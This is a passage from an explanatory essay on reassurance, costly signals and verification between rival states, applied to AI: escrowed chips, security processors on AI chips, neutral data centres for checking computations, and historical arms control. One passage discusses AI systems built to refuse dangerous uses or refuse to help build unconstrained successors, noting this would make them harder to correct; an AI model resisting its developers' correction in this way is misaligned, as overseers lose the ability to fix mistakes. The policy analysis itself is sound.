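With these payoffs, the concession works when the first-round stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of the second-round stakes. At 20 per cent, a hostile state would also concede, to exploit its rival's trust later, so the concession would prove nothing. At 50 per cent, only a benign state would concede. At 80 per cent, even a benign state would find the risk too great. If trust falls to 10 per cent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent, but it never disappears entirely. Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result does not contradict this, because their model allowed only messages with no direct effect on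 payoffs.

When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, concessions did work best at intermediate stakes, but the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. Pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, whereas Kydd's theory implies that smaller first steps should make up for it. Governments also cannot set the stakes of a concession as exactly as an experimenter can.

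A state can make such a concession by itself, but the rival must still notice it and understand what the state gave up. A speech may help with that, though it would prove nothing alone. Kydd applies his theory to the reassurance strategies of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader.

### Restraint by a state that may pull far ahead

A sudden lead in AI could produce the kind of shift that Powell describes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might persuade its rivals that it would not exploit such a lead. They focus on a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to get one's way across every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide this advantage, but a rival that expected the United States to gain it might attack first. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten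 other countries' survival despite having the means to do so.

Signals can be sorted by a scheme that scholars developed in stages. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) separated signals that tie a leader's hands from those that sink costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more kinds by classifying signals according to when a state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct.

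| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Does it need talks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | No |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad | Only with the host country |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | Yes, at least with the third party |

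Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which shows a willingness to fight because it is worth its cost only if there is a war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the state recovers its money by staying peaceful.

In the model, the United States sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by using it, and either type of government would lose 20 in a war beforehand. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would also keep its chance of gaining 100. The rival therefore cannot tell them apart by any sunk cost, or by costs borne in instalments.

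Tied hands and reducible costs can work, because how much the government loses depends on what it does. The penalty has to be at least 100, the aggressive government's entire gain, just as the forfeit in the prisoner's dilemma had to cover the gain from arming alone. With a penalty that large, both types hold back, so the rival no longer needs to know which type it faces.

Kydd's test is hard to apply here for a related reason. It works only if a hostile state is tempted to exploit its rival immediately. A state that expects overwhelming power in a few years has strong reason to wait, and any concession it can make today may be tiny compared with what will be at stake later.

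Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that seem heavy now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country gains from it, and other governments may have lost the power to retaliate.

The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Officials leave, and those who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In the model, a rival that has received a convincing signal still attacks if the chance of such a change exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as a war now, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10 per cent.

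Quek's experiments give some evidence for using reducible costs. He asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war over territory, after telling them the kind and size of the cost it had accepted. All four kinds made the threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The respondents were members of the public judging threats, and a government judging a promise of restraint has more reason to be suspicious.

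Patell and Guest favour AI chips as the escrow. The United States could keep many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas money would eventually have to go back to its owner, and an aggressive government would then be free to act. It is unclear how many chips would be enough. A country strong enough to overwhelm its rival might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

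A government can give private assurances it doesn't intend to keep, so Patell and Guest treat diplomacy as a complement to these measures. Governments need diplomacy to negotiate an escrow and to find out whether the other side believes their signals. Because officials and their aims change, regular contact also gives a rival more current evidence than a pledge made years ago.

### Removing the option

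What Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee makes it very difficult or impossible for a state to do what its rival fears. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries no matter who gives the order. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and a rival would also have to be sure that no secret systems existed.

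Even a reliable guarantee could leave gaps. A system that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that lead to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Each system could in principle refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. But that would make AI systems harder to correct if their developers had made a mistake, and somebody could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

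Other guarantees could be built into weapons. An active shield, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its sensors would have to work even if an enemy tried to trick them into keeping it locked during an attack, or its owner tried to trick them into unlocking it when there has been no attack. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

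Automatic degradation would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide to, for instance by cutting power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could do great damage, so the heavier the punishment, the more certain a government would want to be about the trigger.

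A state could install such locks alone, but its rival would have little reason to trust a lock it had not examined. The two sides would probably also have to agree on what counts as an attack, and each would have reason to propose a test it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest consider escrows, shields and automatic penalties speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

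### When the rival is unsure

The hardest rival to reassure is one that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Patell and Guest doubt that restraint could fully reassure such a rival without major technical breakthroughs. They think a rival is more likely to be uncertain, which makes reassurance easier.

Suppose a rival puts three chances at 50 per cent each: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would then use it to dominate others. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent, just above the 10 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. Measures that cut the third chance to 35 per cent would lower the combined risk to about 9 per cent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same measures would leave the risk at 35 per cent, and the rival would attack.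 Reassurance also need not last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

Weak signals may therefore be worth sending, and the United States could send several without negotiating. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a strike by AI-derived weapons. But new rules for such weapons could alarm a rival, which might take them as a sign that the United States expected to have the weapons soon.

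## Checking that the other side complies

In the prisoner's dilemma, a forfeit of more than 2 points was enough to stop a state from arming, but only because the state was certain to lose it. A state that arms in secret may lose nothing. Its rival therefore needs verification, a way to find out whether the state is keeping its promise.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival catches a cheat, and *F* the penalty for being caught. A state that arms while its rival shows restraint gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) but loses *qF* on average, so cheating brings no net gain when *qF* is at least 2. If *q* is one half, *F* must be at least 4. If *q* is one tenth, *F* must be at least 20, four times the largest payoff in the table. False alarms raise the required penalty because they punish states that kept their word. If inspectors catch a cheat half the time but wrongly accuse an honest state one time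 in ten, *F* must be at least 5 rather than 4.

In the repeated game the penalty for cheating is retaliation, which cannot start until the rival notices. If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheating state gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later one. Let δ be the weight on the next round. When total payoffs are multiplied by 1 − δ, cheating is worth 5 − 4δ³ and restraint is worth 3. Restraint is therefore at least as good when δ³ is at least one half, which means δ must be at least about 0.79, compared with 0.5 when the rival notices after one round. If cheating goes unseen for ten rounds, δ must be at least about 0.93.

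Detection often happens by chance rather than after a fixed delay. If the rival has a chance *q* of noticing a violation in each round, δ must be at least 1/(1 + *q*) for the agreement to hold. That threshold is 0.67 when *q* is one half and 0.8 when *q* is one quarter, so a government with a δ of 0.7 would keep the agreement only in the first case.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

A state could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do this, even though militaries cost the world about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. If inspections had no effect on the military balance, the two could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make them as thorough as necessary.

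Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

Suppose the penalty for cheating is 4, so the share of cheats that inspectors catch, *q*, must be at least one half. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state, and attacking is worth 2 + 3*q* because better inspections reveal better targets. Attacking is then worth more than keeping the agreement whenever *q* is above one third. Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating are therefore too dangerous to allow, and there is no agreement. If attacking were worth only 2 + *q*, any *q* from one half upwards would satisfy both states.

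The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to visit more places more often. It is also worse if the sites hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon.

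Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Nearly all the visits it blocked were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed its people in earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons.

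Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The recordings support the claim about inspections better than the claim about war. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so avoiding war would have required inspections to continue indefinitely and Washington to believe that they would.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, since hawks in a legislature can block a treaty they consider too weak. Coe and Vaynman reply that more thorough inspections would satisfy the hawks if the inspections carried no risk. Besides Iraq, they examine the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off explains only part of that spending,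 and the size of that part is unknown.

### Satellites, spies and inspectors

A state can do some checking without its rival's consent, using satellites and other equipment to watch from outside. Arms controllers call these national technical means. On-site inspection does require consent, and the two sides have to negotiate where inspectors may go, how often and with how much notice.

Between the world wars, spies and newspapers were enough for states to check that their rivals kept to limits on battleships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and a French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". The Washington and London naval treaties therefore limited large warships without inspections, and the treaties held until the mid-1930s.

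The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so a count of military aircraft would have meant little without inspections. Allied inspectors had shown in defeated Germany that inspections could work. But Britain did not want foreigners to see how far its own stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

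Satellites later made some nuclear weapons as easy to count as battleships. Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. By 1972 both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarines, and they signed SALT I, the first strategic arms limitation agreement, which did not include inspections. The comparison is imperfect because a 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

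The means of checking also influenced what the two sides agreed to limit. Satellites could detect launchers but could not count missiles, so SALT I limited launchers. Checking from outside did not need consent, but talks still made it more reliable, because the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it banned could be moved by truck at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal factory.

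One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage and showed which missile was leaving, without revealing anything else about it. American experts had to explain the device to Soviet negotiators, which would have been nearly impossible if the two governments had not been talking.

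Soviet leaders had meanwhile come to see inspections as less dangerous. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers concluded that the army was mostly trying to hide its own disorganisation. The final treaty provided for several kinds of inspection, including a permanent watch at the gates of one factory in each country. Better technology and the Soviet leaders' lower estimate of the risk both contributed to the agreement, so it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

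The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut long-range nuclear weapons, used both satellites and inspections to check compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment that separated three tasks: gathering information, judging how much a violation would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time. The third task matters because detecting cheating does not help a state that can no longer respond.

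### What a rival could check in AI

Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide, as battleships were. But just as an aircraft factory can make both civilian and military planes, the same building can serve ordinary customers one day and train a dangerous model the next.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI agreements states could verify. It finds that watching from outside can show roughly how much a country is investing in chips and power, but is of limited use for learning what the chips are doing. The table combines methods from this paper with some from *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025).

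| What a rival wants to know | How it could find out | Does it need consent? |
|---|---|---|
| How much a country is investing in data centres and power | Satellites and other intelligence | No |
| Whether it has secret data centres | Satellite images of unexplained buildings, spies, a watch on AI researchers | No, but small sites may escape notice |
| How many advanced chips it has, and where | Chipmakers' records, a registry, spot inspections | Yes, for a full count |
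| What its data centres are computing | Security devices on the chips or the network | Yes |
| Whether it has better algorithms | Spies, interviews with staff | Yes, for interviews |

Algorithms are hard to check because they are only ideas and code. Better algorithms also weaken limits on hardware by letting a developer build an equally capable model with fewer chips. A developer might also divide a training run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve fast and that dividing the work will cost little, so that their proposals would still work if the problem turns out to be hard.

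Their proposal for checking computations works in four steps:

1. Hardware in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, including the model and its code. This is a short string that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The state being checked later sends the data itself to a neutral data centre, which both sides built and both guard.
3. A program there confirms that the data match the earlier string, and then tests whether the computation broke any rule.
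4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

If this worked perfectly, a rival would learn only whether a state had complied, so the transparency–security trade-off would disappear. In practice, both sides would have to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously to make sure no data bypassed the system. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Adding new features to chips would take several years, but states might be able to design and install separate devices on network connections within months.

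Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect checks on AI in weapons to remain limited even then, because weapons have to move and their owners have strong reasons to keep their workings secret.

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for such schemes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. The Iran agreement suggests that company data centres will be easier for inspectors to enter than military ones. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, which governments can do long before any treaty exists.

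### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a case that shows or resists tampering. They call the result a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could report what the chip had done or prevent the chip from breaking a rule.

An agreement could use only the reports. Each state could still run whatever it liked on its chips, but it would have to prove to the others that it had kept to the agreed limits. If it failed to prove this, the others would retaliate, probably by no longer keeping to the limits.

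An agreement could instead have the chips enforce the rules, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. The chips would accept a change in the rules only if all the major participants, or a large majority of them, had signed it. A state could not then leave quickly, because its existing chips would still enforce the rules. It would have to make new chips without these controls, which would give its rivals time to react.

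Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement based only on reports would probably be more stable. If one state secretly found a way to unlock its chips, an enforcement agreement would leave its rivals' chips locked while it raced ahead. Under a reporting agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating. Enforcement also requires the processor to recognise a dangerous computation, but the danger often depends on what someone later does with the result. If a reporting agreement collapses, however, every state has a large stock of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

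They support this judgement with a simple model. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each state and winning a race is worth 1.5. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any race. If the first state to cheat has a probability *p* of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, or 1.35*p*. This is less than the value of cooperating if *p* is below 0.74. Quick detection keeps *p* close to one half, since neither side gets much of a head start.

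The threshold depends heavily on what a government thinks it could win or lose. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If defeat is worth 0.5 and winning 1.5, the threshold is 0.61. If defeat is worth 0.5 and winning 2, each state would rather race than cooperate with only an even chance of winning, and no amount of checking would help.

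The processors would also need checking. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 per cent. If they had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and one may be enough to steal a powerful model. To reduce the need for trust, two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every chip, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

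Governments would have to account for older chips as well. Aarne and Petrie propose a census and expect that states could exempt the graphics chips in home computers, because a large stockpile of them would be hard to hide. Small groups could still use those chips to adapt or run existing models. A government might also report some of its registered chips as lost and move them to a secret site. Chips that stopped working without a regularly renewed licence would make this harder, but whoever issued the licences could also switch off a rival's data centres.

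### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Even a good system of checks may become less useful over time. Gan models an agreement in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up would take longer than six months because, in the model, the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

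The pause stops research but lets both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later a follower cheats, the more computing power it starts with and the faster it catches up. This leaves the leader less time to detect the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one advances and its rival doesn't respond, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating undetected, but being caught in time cuts its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1. Under the earlier rule, the probability *q* of catching a cheat in time must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the available time shrinks, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep *q* at that level.

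| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections per month needed, on average | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The third column gives the average rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat. Racing is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The limit comes at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. If the leader takes two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the limit comes earlier, at month 10.9.

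Cheaper monitoring would let the agreement last longer, until month 31.8 at half the cost. At double the cost, the agreement could not begin. If the follower also had to prove that it matched the leader's safety research, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. An agreement between closer rivals is harder to sustain. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

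These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months. Gan also treats catching up with the frozen leader as decisive. But in the main example, the leader would still be first to reach the final level of AI, even if it waited until the end of a three-year pause to restart. Other omissions make the dates too optimistic. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

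The threat of retaliation may not be credible either. If a race carried the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe that Gan's simulation gives, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement could last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

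### Checking without talks

If two governments refuse to talk, each can still use satellites, spies and public records to estimate how many large data centres the other has. These estimates are enough for tacit coordination on how much to build, in which each holds back as long as it sees the other doing so. Aarne and Petrie note that even a formal cap on total data-centre computing power would require only good tracking of the chip supply, not special devices on chips. Without access to the other side's records, the count would be rougher, so a limit based on it would have to leave room for error.

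Such a limit would also address the shrinking time to respond in Gan's model, which shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If neither country added computing power, a follower that cheated in the second year would need as long to catch up as one that cheated on the first day. Better algorithms could still shorten that time, and neither country could see the other's algorithms from outside.

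A limit on building data centres has the drawback of restricting harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the loss to their economies might have been too great. Governments that see data centres as a source of growth may also consider the economic loss from limiting them too great.

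A government can also make itself easier to check without asking for anything in return. It could publish figures on its chips and power use, admit outside inspectors to its commercial data centres, or fund research on verification devices that a later agreement could use. Its rival could compare some of the figures with satellite images. But a government that opens its sites when its rival does not takes on the security risk of inspections and learns nothing about its rival, so it is likely to open only sites where it has little to hide.

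Two governments that will not talk cannot check what each other's data centres compute. The neutral data centre, the network devices and the security processors all require both sides to examine the same equipment and agree on what counts as a violation. Without talking, the governments could perhaps limit how much computing power each builds, but neither could verify the other's promise not to train a particular kind of model.

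## Why governments refuse to talk, and what they can still coordinate

A government's refusal to talk to a rival may cover only one subject. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed lowering the limit on American and Russian long-range warheads by about a third. Sokov and Potter recount in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Moscow would not consider the proposal unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Similarly, the United States and China kept discussing other matters while their official AI talks were paused.

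A broader refusal rules out all official contact, but governments seldom avoid contact completely. The United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China until 1979, thirty years after its founding, but ambassadors of the two countries met more than 130 times between 1955 and 1970, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw.

A government can also decline a call in an emergency, as China's defence ministry did in February 2023. Even a refusal that lasts only a few days can do great harm, because an explanation is most useful before the other side has reacted.

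### The fear of looking weak

In wartime, a government that asks for talks may appear to be losing. In *The Costs of Conversation*, Mastro argues that fear of giving this impression explains why states at war so often refuse to meet. In slides published by the research company NSI (2019), she says the risk of offering talks depends on how likely the enemy is to read the offer as weakness and how much it could do in response. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Mastro and Siegel (2023) formally model one such response, in which the enemy fights harder because it thinks one more push will win the war.

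Suppose, for example, that A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is close to collapse. A state close to collapse would ask for talks 80 per cent of the time, and a resilient one only 20 per cent of the time. A request from B then raises A's estimate to 80 per cent. If A would launch a new offensive whenever it was more than 60 per cent sure that B was close to collapse, the request would bring on the offensive, even if B was in no danger of collapse and only wanted to end a stalemate.

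Suppose instead that B has recently shown its strength, so A's initial estimate is only 20 per cent. The same request raises the estimate to 50 per cent, and A does not attack. North Vietnam, one of Mastro's cases, fits this pattern. It turned down American offers for three years while the bombing grew heavier. In April 1968 it agreed to meet, after the Tet offensive had shown that its forces could still strike all over South Vietnam and after President Johnson had cut back the bombing.

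The argument is weaker in peacetime, when a rival has no offensive to intensify. If only desperate governments request meetings, a request looks desperate, but a rival can't infer weakness from a meeting held every spring, because nobody had to ask for it. A government that worries about looking weak therefore has a reason to set up regular talks while relations are calm.

### Talks as a reward, a leak or a cover

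Another objection is that talking rewards a rival that has behaved badly. *Diplomatic Sanctions as a U.S. Foreign Policy Tool* describes critics who regard engagement with hostile regimes as close to appeasement, because it signals acceptance of conduct that other states should condemn. American leaders had a similar concern about the communist government in Beijing, and for decades they recognised the government in Taiwan as China's instead. One possible answer is to talk without conferring recognition, as the American and Chinese ambassadors did in Geneva and Warsaw. The objection is stronger against a summit, because an isolated leader may value the photographs more than anything in the agreement.

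Talks can also give away secrets. Japan had good reason in 1903 not to tell Russia how much its army had improved. But a government can attend a meeting and still refuse to answer a question, and it gains from sharing some secrets. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted as Schelling (2005), Thomas Schelling points out that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages, drank from the same glass and even exchanged spies so that each would receive information it could believe.

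The most serious objection is that a dishonest rival will use talks to gain time or respectability. Good Authority cites research showing that direct deals with an adversary can prolong a war if one side only wants to delay. The Anglo-German naval agreement of June 1935 is a peacetime example. Without France's consent, Britain accepted a German surface fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British fleet's tonnage, far more than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. Germany then gave false figures for its largest ships, telling the British that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons when the true figure was above 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

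The agreement itself may have added little to German strength. Germany was already rearming, and its shipyards worked so slowly that its surface fleet was still well below the 35 per cent limit when war began. The agreement probably did Britain more harm politically, because Britain had approved a breach of the peace treaty and angered the ally it most needed.

Before the First World War, it was Germany that refused. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed in Parliament that both countries take a "naval holiday". If Germany did not build the three battleships it planned for the following year, Britain would not build the five it would otherwise need to stay ahead. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Churchill repeated the offer in 1913, and Germany declined again.

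German leaders refused because a pause would have preserved Britain's lead and left German shipyards idle. But refusing did not help them catch up, since Britain kept building and entered the war in 1914 with a clear lead in modern battleships. Cheating on a pause would also have been difficult because battleships were hard to hide. In 1935 the British could count German ships too, but they had to take Germany's word for how much each one displaced. A government that fears deception would therefore do better to work out what it can check than to refuse to meet.

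### What refusal costs

In *Diplomacy Derailed*, Maller (2010) examines the American practice of punishing other states by withdrawing diplomats or limiting contact. She finds that the United States loses information and intelligence about the other state, and some of its ability to communicate with and influence it. Cutting contact may even make economic sanctions less effective. One likely reason is that a government under sanctions needs to know what it must do to end them and be able to say when it has done so.

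The harm from cutting off contact is difficult to measure. Governments mostly cut contact with states they already have bad relations with, so poor results afterwards may come from the quarrel rather than the loss of contact.

American jets shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023. CNN (2023) reported that the Pentagon immediately requested a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. A Chinese military spokesman, Tan Kefei, later confirmed the refusal. According to The Washington Times (2023), he said the American use of force against what China called a civilian balloon had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue".

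Chinese officials received the request and chose to turn it down, so the technology was not at fault. Tan explained the refusal as if the other side had to earn a call by good behaviour. That condition makes sense for a state visit, but a crisis is bound to spoil the atmosphere, so a channel that depends on the atmosphere will be unavailable during a crisis.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the failure to arrange a conversation had complicated the White House's efforts to avoid further escalation. But no clash followed, and the American secretary of state met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks later. The balloon was already down when the Pentagon called, so there was little left to misread. The refusal could have been much more dangerous if the two militaries had still been manoeuvring around each other.

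### Focal points and the non-use of gas

Governments that do not negotiate may still keep to the same limit if one possible limit stands out. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, which each side chooses because it expects the other to choose it too. Zeckhauser recalls Schelling's examples of strangers trying to pick the same number, or to meet in New York City without having arranged a place or time. When Schelling asked people in Connecticut where and when they would try to meet, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People who had never arrived in New York by train might have chosen somewhere else, and two rival governments may also disagree about which limit is obvious.

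Schelling's main wartime example was poison gas. Both sides in Europe had large stocks of it during the Second World War, but neither used it systematically in battle. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he explains why the limit was a total ban rather than a partial one. "Some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. He lists several partial rules the armies could have followed, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in projectiles or only after a warning. If each side had picked at random from those four rules and a total ban, they would have matched one time in five.

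It is also easier to tell when a total ban has been broken. If a rule allowed gas against soldiers only, a cloud that drifted into a town might be a breach or an accident. Recognizing a breach mattered because the only penalty was that the enemy would use gas too.

Two sides that recognize a focal point still need a reason to stop there. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, attributes the restraint on using gas to fear of retaliation. The Western Allies kept gas ready and would have used it if the enemy had used it first. The exceptions support this account. Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, and neither victim could reply in kind.

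There are other explanations. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that Germany began the war unable to deliver many of its newest chemical agents. Fear of retaliation weighed heavily on its armed forces, but early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials also made gas a lower priority. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, notes that armies had used gas in only a few of the roughly 200 wars since 1918, whereas tanks, aircraft and machine guns had quickly become standard. Many of those wars must have involved an enemy without gas, so most armies probably found the weapon unhelpful or distasteful as well as risky.

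Deterrence seems a poor explanation for why Germany did not use nerve agents in battle in the last months of the war, when its leaders had little left to lose. As War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?* points out, the Nazis held back even though they were murdering prisoners with gas. In 1943, a German chemist reportedly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. They could not, so a false belief may have helped prevent chemical warfare between the two sides.

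Like the truces in the trenches, the limit on gas needed no negotiation during the fighting, but it rested on a treaty and on public threats and promises. The European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war. Schelling thought the protocol did not explain the restraint by itself, but it had given both sides a rule that each could keep as long as the other did. Churchill warned in a 1942 broadcast that Britain would retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use it first.

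Neither the treaty nor the threats provided a way to explain an accident. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. Hundreds of people suffered burns. Doctors did not know the cause at first, until an American medical officer established that the gas came from the Allies' own cargo and not from German bombs. If he had concluded that the Germans had dropped it, the Allies might have retaliated for a gas attack that never happened.

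### Osgood's reciprocated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood saw some hope in the great powers' readiness to respond to each other's military moves, because they might respond to peaceful moves too. He made this argument to a student disarmament group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). In his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called his method for encouraging such responses graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

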